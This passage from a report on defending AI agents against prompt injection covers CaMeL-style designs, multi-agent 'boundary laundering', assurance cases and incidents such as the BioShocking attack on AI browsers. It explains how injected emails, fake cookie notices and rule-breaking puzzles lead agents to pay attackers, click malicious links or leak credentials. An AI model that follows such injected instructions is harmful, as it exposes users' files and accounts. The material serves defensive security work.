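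With GPT-5.2, an agent written in LLMbda, which has the stronger proof, completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. It did so partly because the planning model could declare in advance that certain untrusted data may pass the checks. Such a declaration weakens the protection against that data, and the proof does not cover whether the declaration was wise.

### What gets through

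None of these systems can prevent an email from making a summary false. The quarantined model has to process the email to summarise it, and Costa and colleagues note that an injection could make it return an empty summary. FIDES could refuse to pass on any text that depends on untrusted data, but then the assistant couldn't forward a summary of a stranger's email. The user may also carry out an injected instruction if it appears in the summary. Tallam and Miller describe a document that contains an instruction to forward a file to an outside address.

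Attackers can also put harmful values into permitted actions. If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has replaced that bill, the assistant follows the request literally by paying the attacker. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs against the agent written in LLMbda, and both were of this kind. To block them, the agent would have had to refuse to act on anything in the file. Garby and colleagues tried that restriction with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, and its completed runs fell from 36 to 30 of 48. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one of several legitimate products.

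In the computer-use version of CaMeL, the attacker can choose among branches that the plan already contains, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent, whose plan included closing cookie notices, clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. A policy for the clicking tool would hardly help, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

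Side channels reveal information through behaviour that the policy doesn't cover. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times, so the website's owner can learn the number by counting the requests. Response times and error messages can also leak information. One leaked bit matters little if the secret is a long contract, but it may be enough to reveal whether someone has passed a medical test.

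Open-ended requests undermine the separation itself. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In two of the reruns without policies, CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could trigger any action. The attack succeeded without changing the plan. How much this matters depends on the job. Costa and colleagues classify the right sequence of actions as dependent on the data in 43.8% of the banking tasks, 42.9% of the Slack tasks and only 5% of the office tasks. An email assistant that mostly searches, summarises and forwards should therefore be less affected than one that has to work through other people's instructions.

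A correct policy also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transactions' descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them. GPT-4o judged a payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the decision used only trusted data.

### Asking the user

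When a policy can't tell a legitimate action from an attack, the software can ask the user. This works well if the user pays attention, as the zero in Progent's manual-review test suggests. But users trying to get through their email aren't looking for bad rules the way a reviewer in an experiment is. People also learn to approve without reading when the questions are frequent. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jetlagged.

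Approval therefore works better when requests for it are rare. Only 6% of Progent's proposed rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. Tallam and Miller suggest dividing CaMeL's actions into three levels. Reading public or openly shared data would require no confirmation, changing the user's own files would require quick confirmation if the change depended on untrusted data, and irreversible or external actions would require strong confirmation. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it on CaMeL.

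An approval prompt that says only "Send this email?" gives the user almost no basis for a decision. Because CaMeL tracks where data came from, it could instead ask whether to send the Hartley contract to an address that appears only in an email from a stranger. Even then, a user who expects Bob to have a new address may approve a false one. Approval moves the decision to someone who may have information the software lacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision is right.

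### When CaMeL agents call one another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, but even if each agent has a guarantee, the whole system may not. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) makes this a central claim of its research agenda. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates it for CaMeL.

The paper's example has a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL without policies. The user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

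The database agent returns the records, and the coordinator has them summarised. Neither agent's planning model receives the text, so neither plan changes. But the coordinator then sends the messaging agent an instruction that includes the summary, with the injection still in it. The messaging agent treats everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its planning model receives the attacker's text as trusted and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. A policy in the messaging agent might not have helped, because the text had lost the tag that marked it as untrusted.

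The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything from a tool's output. The other carries data as variables with their tags still attached. The receiving agent's planning model can use these variables but not inspect them.

The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit the boundary, so the small difference between 0.2% and zero is weak evidence of how easily an attacker who knew about it could do so.

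On a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, which simulates industrial maintenance work, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because a task turned out partway through to need a step that the agent's plan did not include.

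Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes instructions from one other agent. It does not yet cover agents that share a memory or write to each other freely. The current software also inherits the CaMeL interpreter's error with untaken branches, but not its error with reruns.

### Safer designs or more robust models

Willison's basic argument for enforcing security outside the model is that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. A rule enforced outside the model, such as one about recipients, also stays in force when the developer replaces the model.

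Supporters of more robust models can reply that the remaining risk is now often much smaller than 1%, while the alternatives have large drawbacks. In the tests with several agents, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. A company that adopted CaMeL on this evidence would lose a noticeable amount of utility without preventing any additional attacks. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles with a single cloud provider's permission system. A robust model needs no policies, can handle open-ended requests, and may detect that a bill looks fraudulent or that a summary is misleading.

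The weak point in this reply is the evidence for robustness. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Adaptive attackers have done much better against strong models. For example, Google DeepMind's agents broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios. A check that doesn't depend on the model is worth a considerable loss of convenience for an action as serious as sending out a contract, but probably not for a newsletter summary.

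Developers can combine enforcement outside the model with models that better resist attacks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. In both cases it blocked over 90% of the attacks that succeeded against the model alone, so the two kinds of defence mostly failed on different attacks. Better models also make strict designs more practical, because their plans anticipate more of what might happen.

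The email assistant's developer could start with a fixed check on every outgoing message and file, since sending something to one wrong recipient can cause irreversible harm. Requests with a predictable sequence of steps could run under a design like CaMeL's. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the assistant could switch to a session without access to private files. The developer would still rely on the model's own resistance to malicious instructions there, but a successful attack could do less damage.

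## Building a security assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that links a security claim to the evidence and assumptions it rests on. For example, an email assistant may have a fairly robust model, a check on outgoing messages and a user who can approve exceptions. Each defence has its own test results, and someone has to decide whether the defences together give enough protection. With the argument written down, people who didn't build the assistant can follow the reasoning and look for any step that fails.

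### Origins and parts

Engineers first wrote such arguments, called safety cases, for systems that can kill people. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the UK first required them in its 1984 regulations on major industrial hazards, and the nuclear, rail and aviation industries adopted them later. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the central idea to the 1970s, when safety cases began to need an argument for how the design, checks and tests together make a system safe. In the 1990s, engineers started to set out the argument as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom.

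One way to draw the tree is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The international standard 15026-2, part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines the parts of an assurance case without prescribing a notation. The names vary, but the main parts are these:

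- A claim is a statement that is either true or false. GSN calls it a goal.
- The context fixes what the claim covers, such as the release, the period and the threat model.
- The argument explains why the smaller claims, taken together, establish the larger one.
- Evidence is a test report, a proof, a design document or anything else tangible that supports a claim. Under 15026-2, each item must come with its scope, its uncertainty and its own assumptions.
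- An assumption is a statement that the case deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A defeater is a reason that would overturn the argument.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, for example that a tester has stolen a file. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the testers attacked release 4.1 and the claim is about 4.2. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason to doubt that the claim follows from it. For example, the software may check every outgoing email, as the tests show, but file text may leave through web addresses. Since 2021, GSN has had symbols for challenging any part of a case and for crossing out a part that a challenge has defeated.

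A neat diagram can still contain a bad argument. The SCSC group warns that using GSN doesn't make an argument true, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets no requirements for the quality of a case's contents.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a way to judge evidence that helps with this. The question is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, one measure they describe is

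(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

The measure is near 0 for worthless evidence and near 1 for very strong evidence. Of the two test teams described earlier, one would find an existing attack 90% of the time and the other would find it 20% of the time. If no practical attack exists, both will report finding none. If one does exist, the first team will report none 10% of the time and the second 80%. The measure is therefore 0.82 for the first team's report and 0.11 for the second's, although the two reports may read the same. For most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgments such as "low" or "high" over precise numbers.

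### Proposals for language models

In 2024, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues took an early step towards assurance cases that address attacks on language models. They sort defences into five layers: the user interface, checks on input, the model itself, checks on output, and whatever uses the output. They place the assurance case in a sixth layer, which manages the other five as new attacks appear.

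Two example security assurance cases have been drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The first, for a model that translates computer code, relies on tests that the translated program still behaves like the original and on a search for common vulnerabilities. It also includes the counter-claim that attackers might use complex edge cases the defences don't cover. The second, for a model that handles ordinary language, relies partly on filters that reject improbable text or reword the input.

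Including the counter-claims was a good idea, but the top claims are too broad. "Robust to adversarial attacks" doesn't specify an attacker or a time period, so it would be hard to refute. Both examples are also about harmful output, while the email assistant's developer is worried about a stolen contract. Bueno Momčilović's follow-up, *OntoGSN* (2025), turns GSN into a machine-readable vocabulary so that software can help people manage and extend a case.

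A November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues shows how little published evidence a security assurance case could draw on. They examined 120 studies of the security of models offered as services. Only 15 of the 50 studies that propose defences involved a test on a production service, compared with 45 of the 70 that attack or measure such services. None of the studies examined how defences at different layers of a service work together, so a developer who combines several has to test the combination.

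A developer who rents a model may unknowingly test one model and deploy another, which could undermine any test. A mid-2024 audit of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models found that 11 produced output that differed statistically from that of the published weights. Customers can detect such a difference by comparing samples of output, but only if they have the original weights. With a closed model, they can only check whether the service has changed since they last sampled it.

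### A case for the email assistant

The top claim is that no file content reaches an address the user has not approved. As set out earlier, it applies to release 4.2 in the first quarter of 2027, against an outsider who can send unlimited emails and practise on another copy but cannot log in or change the software. All figures in this example are invented.

The software labels text from the user's files and anything derived from it, such as a summary. Before a message or web request leaves, a permission check reads the label and the destination, and the software blocks the message or request if it would send file text to an unapproved address. The assurance case depends on five smaller claims.

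| Claim | Evidence that counts | Strength | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: it rarely tries to send files to an attacker | Adaptive attacks on this release, in which the best email found works in 2% of runs | Weak, because a better attacker may write a better email | A more effective email, or a different model behind the same service |
| Permission check: no text with a file label leaves for an unapproved address | Code review, tests of every kind of input, and a firewall that blocks every other connection | Strong, because the code compares an address with a list, whatever the email says | A way out that avoids the check |
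| Label tracking: everything derived from a file carries its label | Tests that follow file text through summaries, translations, drafts and memory | Moderate, because engineers can test each path but may overlook one | A summary that the assistant saves as a note and reopens the next day without a label |
| User approval: only the user can approve an address, and the user understands the request | Trials that mix false requests with genuine ones | Weak, because people in a trial pay more attention | Users who approve without reading |
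| Detection: staff notice a leak and stop outgoing mail within an hour | Unannounced drills with planted leaks | Moderate, because a drill contains only leaks that someone thought of | An attack that finishes within the hour |

A leak requires the model to attempt one and the outside barrier to let it through. The barrier consists of the permission check, the labels and the approval process, and it works only if all three do. For example, even a perfect permission check can't reliably stop a leak if the text has lost its label.

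Detection doesn't support the top claim, because the contract is already gone by the time the attack is detected. It still belongs in the case because it limits how many customers one attack can reach, which matters when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

The permission check has the best evidence, but that evidence covers only the ways data can leave that the engineers know about. For example, a calendar service may email an event's description to every guest when the event is created. If the assistant can create events, injected instructions could make it put the text of a contract in the description and invite the attacker. The firewall wouldn't help, because the connection to the calendar service is legitimate. The developer has to put that tool behind the check too, and look for other tools that send messages as a side effect.

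### Fixing the weakest part

In the first version of the design, the software asks the user on the spot whether to send file text to a new address. The protection this gives depends on whether the user approves one use of the tool or the exact call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses defences with formal models, treats permission to use a tool once as a limit of one call, which an injection can use up before the user's own reply is sent. In the paper's model, approving the exact call closes this gap and still lets the user's replies through.

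But users can approve the wrong call. Suppose an attacker sends 100 emails, each with a 2% chance of making the model attempt the theft. On average, this produces two false requests for approval. If users approve one in 20 such requests, the attacker has almost a 10% chance of getting a contract, even if the check and the labels are flawless.

This is too high for contracts, so the developer changes the design. The assistant now refuses to send file text to a new address until the user approves the address by typing it into a separate settings page. An attacker's email might still persuade the user to do that, but an email that persuasive could probably get the user to send the contract without the assistant's help. The new design makes the assistant less convenient for anyone who often sends files to new contacts.

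### When a 2% success rate is tolerable

If the model were the only barrier, the attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 emails (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If a stolen contract costs the customer $1 million, the expected loss from this attacker is about $870,000.

Suppose that, with the outside barrier in place, the developer estimates a 0.1% chance of an exploitable flaw in the check during the quarter, a 0.5% chance of one in the labels, and a 0.4% chance that an attacker obtains a false approval. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most 1%, the sum of the three probabilities, so the expected loss from the same attacker is at most $10,000.

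The 1% doesn't depend on the model. Even if the model followed every injected instruction it read, the attacker would still need a flaw in the barrier outside it. The 2% success rate is therefore tolerable only with this barrier. A developer with limited time would do better to look for lost labels than to halve the 2%.

More emails give the attacker more chances to find a flaw in the software, but they don't make a flaw more likely to exist. However, the same flaw would probably exist in every customer's copy, so the 1% is also close to the chance that all customers become vulnerable at once.

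### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose the developer wants to replace the outside barrier with a second language model that filters incoming email. Of 1,000 different test emails, 20 fool the assistant's model and 50 get past the filter. The developer multiplies 2% by 5% and concludes that only 0.1% of emails will do both.

This is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that an email which fools the model is no more likely than any other to get past the filter. The general formula is

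P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model fails)

If the filter misses half of the 20 emails that fool the model, ten emails get past both, and the true rate is 1%. If it misses all 20, the rate is 2% and the filter adds no protection against these attacks. A developer who knows only the separate failure rates of the filter and the model can't rule out any figure from 0% to 2%.

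The two defences are likely to fail together. Both rely on language models to interpret the same email, so a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. Zhou and colleagues warn that attackers can target such a filter together with the model it protects.

Even if the failures were independent, an attacker could use a private copy to search for an email that gets past both defences, then send it to everyone. The 0.1% would then mainly indicate how long that search takes.

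The developer can measure the right quantity by running the emails that fooled the model against the other defence. The result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

Adding the failure probabilities is safer than multiplying them. The earlier sum of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.4% is a valid upper limit however the three failures are related, because any overlap only lowers the true figure. Rules outside the model can still fail from the same cause as the model. For example, one bad configuration file might switch off the permission check and load an older model at the same time.

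### The decision

An assurance case ends in a decision about residual risk, the risk that remains after all defences. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case may leave some doubts, but they ask its writers to identify and examine each one and make a conscious decision about it.

The engineers who wrote the case shouldn't make that decision alone. It belongs to someone who can delay the release and will answer for the loss. The developer's chief executive can accept the risk to the developer's business, but not the risk to a customer's files, so each customer needs to see the estimate and the doubts behind it. A customer that saves $50,000 a quarter in staff time might accept an expected loss of $10,000, while a law firm that would close after a single leak might reasonably refuse. The decision might read:

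> Release 4.2 may go to 20 pilot customers until 31 March 2027. We estimate at most a 1% chance that an outsider could steal a file in that time. Half of this comes from possible errors in label tracking, and a single error could affect all 20 customers. The chief executive accepts the risk to the company, and a director of each customer has accepted in writing the risk to that customer's files. The assistant cannot open folders marked as confidential to third parties. We will switch off sending if anyone finds a way for data to leave without passing the permission check, or finds file text without a label.

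The developer should not deploy the application if the model is the only barrier against a serious and irreversible loss (as with the 87% above), if a known defeater that could overturn the top claim remains unresolved, or if the people who would bear the loss haven't agreed to it. The developer may still be able to release a version that only summarises mail and writes drafts, without any tool that can send text out.

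### Looking only for supporting evidence

The people who write an assurance case usually want the product to go ahead. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known critic of the method. One problem she identifies is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

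The main remedy is to have someone argue the opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a counter-case, an assurance case for the claim that the system fails. For the email assistant, a second team would have to argue that file content does reach an unapproved address. That team would have a strong reason to list the tools that bypass the permission check, so it might well find the calendar problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that some of the challengers come from outside the company.

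Challengers also need a record that others can check. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 things to document about each defeater, derived from a review of 46 papers. For the calendar problem, a card would state who found it and in which release, why it matters, how severe it is, what the developer changed, what risk remains and what should prompt another review, such as a new calendar feature. Gohar and colleagues warn that without such records, developers can game an audit and project false confidence. They tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

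None of this removes the bias completely. The developer still chooses and pays the challengers, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that outside reviewers usually arrive late, when changing the design is expensive.

### Paperwork in place of scrutiny

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*). Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, for turning the safety case into a box-ticking exercise (review quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

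The same thing could easily happen with an email assistant that has run for a year without a known leak. People who expect the answer to be "secure" will fill in the boxes to match, and the finished document may discourage others from looking for problems. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

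The Haddon-Cave review found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can test that claim, but it fits the calendar example, where the argument was valuable because it led to a change in the software. A developer has reason to be suspicious of an assurance case that has never changed the design.

Whether assurance cases improve safety on average is still an open question. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some objections to them rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers always write the case at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

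### Numbers for confidence

A figure such as the 0.5% chance of an error in the labels is hard to justify. NASA (2016) examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in an argument and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered an example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment. The email assistant's case is also only an example, and its 1% is no more reliable than the three guesses used to calculate it.

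Long arguments make the problem worse. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-part fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, and calculated that one must be 99.3% sure of each part to be 95% sure of the whole, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This assumes that all seven parts must be true for the whole to hold, and that the doubts about them are independent. Several different arguments for the same claim could justify more confidence in it.

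Some researchers count resolved defeaters instead, reporting confidence as 9|10 when nine out of ten have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence. The unresolved defeater might be trivial or fatal, and an author could raise the count by listing defeaters that are easy to resolve. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that the developers of Assurance 2.0 now argue that no single measurement can express confidence.

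Rough numbers can still support some decisions. If the chance of a labelling error were 5% instead of 0.5%, the limit on the risk would rise from 1% to 5.5%. This is still far below the 87% for the model alone, so the outside barrier remains the better design even if the guess is too low by a factor of ten. But a customer willing to accept 1% might not accept 5.5%. The case therefore gives good support for choosing between the two designs, but much weaker support for telling a customer that the risk is 1%.

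### Attacks that nobody has listed

In many assurance cases, the developer argues that they have dealt with every item on a list. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this argument is valid only with evidence that the list is complete. Nobody can show that a list of the emails an attacker might write is complete, so a case that addresses known injections one by one will always have a gap.

The email assistant's case avoids part of this problem by instead listing the ways data can leave the software. There may be a dozen of them, and engineers can make the operating system block all other connections. An attacker who invents a new style of injection still has to get the text past the same check, so the case doesn't need to predict the injection. It needs to show that the check covers every way out and that the labels stay attached to the text until it reaches the check.

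That list may be incomplete too, since it leaves out side channels such as response times. The authors can explicitly assume that these leak nothing important, or reduce the risk further if the files are valuable enough. If someone later shows that the assumption is false, the top claim and the decision to deploy both lose their support.

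## Standards, audits and assurance after release

The decision to deploy release 4.2 of the email assistant is valid until 31 March 2027, but some of the evidence behind it may become outdated sooner. The provider may replace the model, the developer may add a tool or edit the system prompt, and researchers will almost certainly publish new attacks. Each of these events undermines part of the evidence, so a developer who knows which test supports which claim doesn't have to repeat every test.

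### Which evidence expires

| What changes | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Adaptive attacks, utility, label tracking, and how often any filter misses the emails that fool this model | Tests of the permission check and of the settings page where users approve addresses |
| A tool or data source | The threat model, the list of ways out, label tests on the new path, and attacks that use the new tool | Tests of the permission check's own code |
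| The system prompt | Adaptive attacks and utility | Tests of the software outside the model |
| Only the published attacks | Adaptive attacks based on the new technique | Tests of any part that the technique doesn't touch |

Engineers should rerun their tests of label tracking when the model changes. The software attaches labels whichever model writes the text, but a more capable model may combine tools in ways that the engineers never saw. An application developer who rents the model may not hear about the change. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, recommends that model developers offer previews and numbered versions so that their customers can test first.

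New tools give attackers new goals. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reports that ChatGPT's Work mode can now send messages, fill in forms and download files in a user's open browser tabs, while its Chat mode can only read them. A test in which no injection sent a message from Chat mode is therefore no evidence about Work mode. A new data source can matter as much as a new tool. If an assistant starts reading a shared calendar, anyone who can add an event could use it to inject instructions.

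Changes to the system prompt are easy to overlook because they look like editing rather than programming. ETSI recommends keeping a log of them.

After a new attack is published, old test results still accurately record what the testers tried, but they are weaker evidence of what attackers can do. The effect depends on the technique. A new style of injection may weaken the claim that the model is robust, but it does not affect the permission check. A software flaw like the fake click in Claude for Chrome defeats user approval, however robust the model is.

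### Keeping the claim valid

The easiest routine is to save every successful attack and rerun it after each change. In the invented test report, the most reliable attack email worked in 31 of 50 reruns. If it fails in all 50 reruns after a fix, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 6%. That bound applies only to the email's original wording, so whoever found the attack should get a chance to revise it.

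Red teams also need to return, preferably with new methods, and should attack the old release alongside the new one. If testers stole four of 20 files from release 4.2 in January, and a newer attacking program steals five from release 4.3 in April, the assistant seems to have got slightly worse. But if the newer program steals nine files from release 4.2, both the attackers and the assistant have improved, and the January result is out of date for customers still using release 4.2.

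A bug bounty adds testers whom the developer did not choose and who can keep looking after the red team's contract ends. To test the whole claim, the bounty should pay for any route by which a planted file could leak, including calendar invitations, not only for prompt injections. Someone also has to act on the reports. ETSI requires a published policy on how outsiders can disclose vulnerabilities.

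Monitoring can put a limit on leaks in ordinary use, as long as the developer knows how good the monitoring is. Suppose the assistant processes *N* emails, each leaks a file with probability *p*, and staff notice a leak with probability *d*. If these events are independent, the chance of noticing no leaks at all is (1 − *pd*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5%, as before, gives an upper bound of

*p* ≈ 3 / (*dN*)

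If a quarter passes without alarms, with a million emails processed and a 50% chance that staff notice each leak, the bound on the leak rate is six per million emails. If staff would notice only 1% of leaks, the bound is 300 per million. The developer can estimate the chance of noticing a leak, *d*, by planting leaks in unannounced drills. The bound applies only to ordinary mail, because an attacker would look for the kind of leak that staff tend to miss.

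Limits on attempts need monitoring as well, because people relax them. Users might complain about the limit of five emails a day from unknown senders, and the developer might raise it to 50. An attacker who needed about two weeks for a 50% chance of success would then need about a day and a half. The developer can also look for accounts that give the assistant hundreds of versions of one email, which may be a sign of an attacker practising. An attacker who spread the practice over many accounts would be harder to spot.

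When something goes wrong, the developer should be able to switch off a single tool for every customer without issuing a new release. Suppose 10,000 users each receive a malicious email that always tricks their assistant into sending mail for the attacker, and the assistants open 2,000 of these emails an hour. Disabling the sending tool after one hour protects the other 8,000 users, and everyone can still read and summarise mail.

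The incident report should identify which claim in the assurance case failed. If a contract leaked through a calendar invitation, the list of ways data can leave the application was incomplete, and the developer should correct it before switching the calendar back on. If a user approved a false address, the estimate of how reliably users catch such errors was probably too optimistic. The developer should also record attempts that the permission check blocked, because they show how often the model fails in real use.

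Developers should be careful about borrowing official definitions for these records. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) One sensible practice is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. But the document defines a control incident as an action that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed, so an incident log based on that definition would leave out successful prompt injections.

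### OpenAI's Atlas

Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, shows how quickly security evidence can become outdated. Fortune (2025) reported that within days of the browser's launch in October 2025, users were sharing prompt injections that worked on it, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in the buttons of a web page. OpenAI already had systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns, a logged-out mode that let the agent work without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that kept users involved on sensitive sites.

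In December, OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against them and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and imitates techniques from real attacks to train against them. This is a good way to keep a product's defences current, but OpenAI's announcement gave no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped. OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, and advised users to avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to go through their email and do whatever is needed.

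Six months later, the security vendor LayerX demonstrated an attack called BioShocking on Atlas and five other AI browsers and extensions (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). A malicious web page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two being five. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules didn't apply, the page told it to copy login credentials from the user's private code repository, and the agent treated this as the next step of the game. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real credentials, and all six products sent it to the attacker. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report on its Comet browser without acting, and three smaller companies never replied.

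OpenAI also introduced a defence that depends less on the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, reports that Lockdown Mode disables live browsing, agent mode and deep research. An injection can't use a disabled function, so this protection should still work after a change of model, provided that nobody adds another way for data to leave.

OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* advised companies to review security again when they moved, citing BioShocking. Attacks collected against Atlas were still useful as regression tests for its replacements, but any success rate measured on Atlas now applied only to a discontinued product.

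### Anthropic's browser extension

Anthropic published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it tested four models in its Chrome extension with no safeguards, with the extension's launch safeguards, and with improved ones. The attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

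| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards hardly helped Opus 4.5. The improved ones helped so much that Sonnet 4, an older model, did better with them than Opus 4.5 did with the original set. Anthropic tested every combination of model and safeguards because a single before-and-after comparison could not have separated the effect of a new model from that of new safeguards.

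Anthropic called an attack success rate of around 1% a meaningful risk, but judged the progress sufficient to extend access from a small preview to all Max plan subscribers.

The 1.4% figure did not cover two later attacks. BioShocking worked on the Claude extension in June 2026, and LayerX said that Anthropic's attempt to fix it had failed. Testing with an attacker limited to known techniques could not have estimated the risk from a new one. The fake clicks followed in July, and no test of prompt injection would have found them because they injected no text. In the same month, Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode recorded no successful attacks. These results are compatible because they concern different attacks and configurations.

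### What standards and laws require

Few rules currently require developers to do any of this work. Besides ETSI's standard, the most relevant documents are Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), OWASP's lists of risks, and the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

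| Document | Does it demand a process, a test or a property? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's standard | Mostly processes, plus a security test before release | Not by itself |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | A property: an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST's initiative | None so far | No |
| IMDA's starter kit | Tests before release | No |
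| OWASP's lists | None: they describe risks and countermeasures | No |

The ETSI standard requires organisations ("shall") to test a system before releasing it, give it only the permissions it needs, assess the risks of each new setting, and maintain an incident plan. It only recommends ("should") that they retest after a major update, use independent testers, and analyse the logs that operators must keep. A company could therefore arguably conform without retesting an updated system or analysing its logs. The standard also requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but does not define which attacks or how often. The catalogue of EVS (2025), Estonia's standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard, so the standard binds a company only if a contract or some other rule requires compliance.

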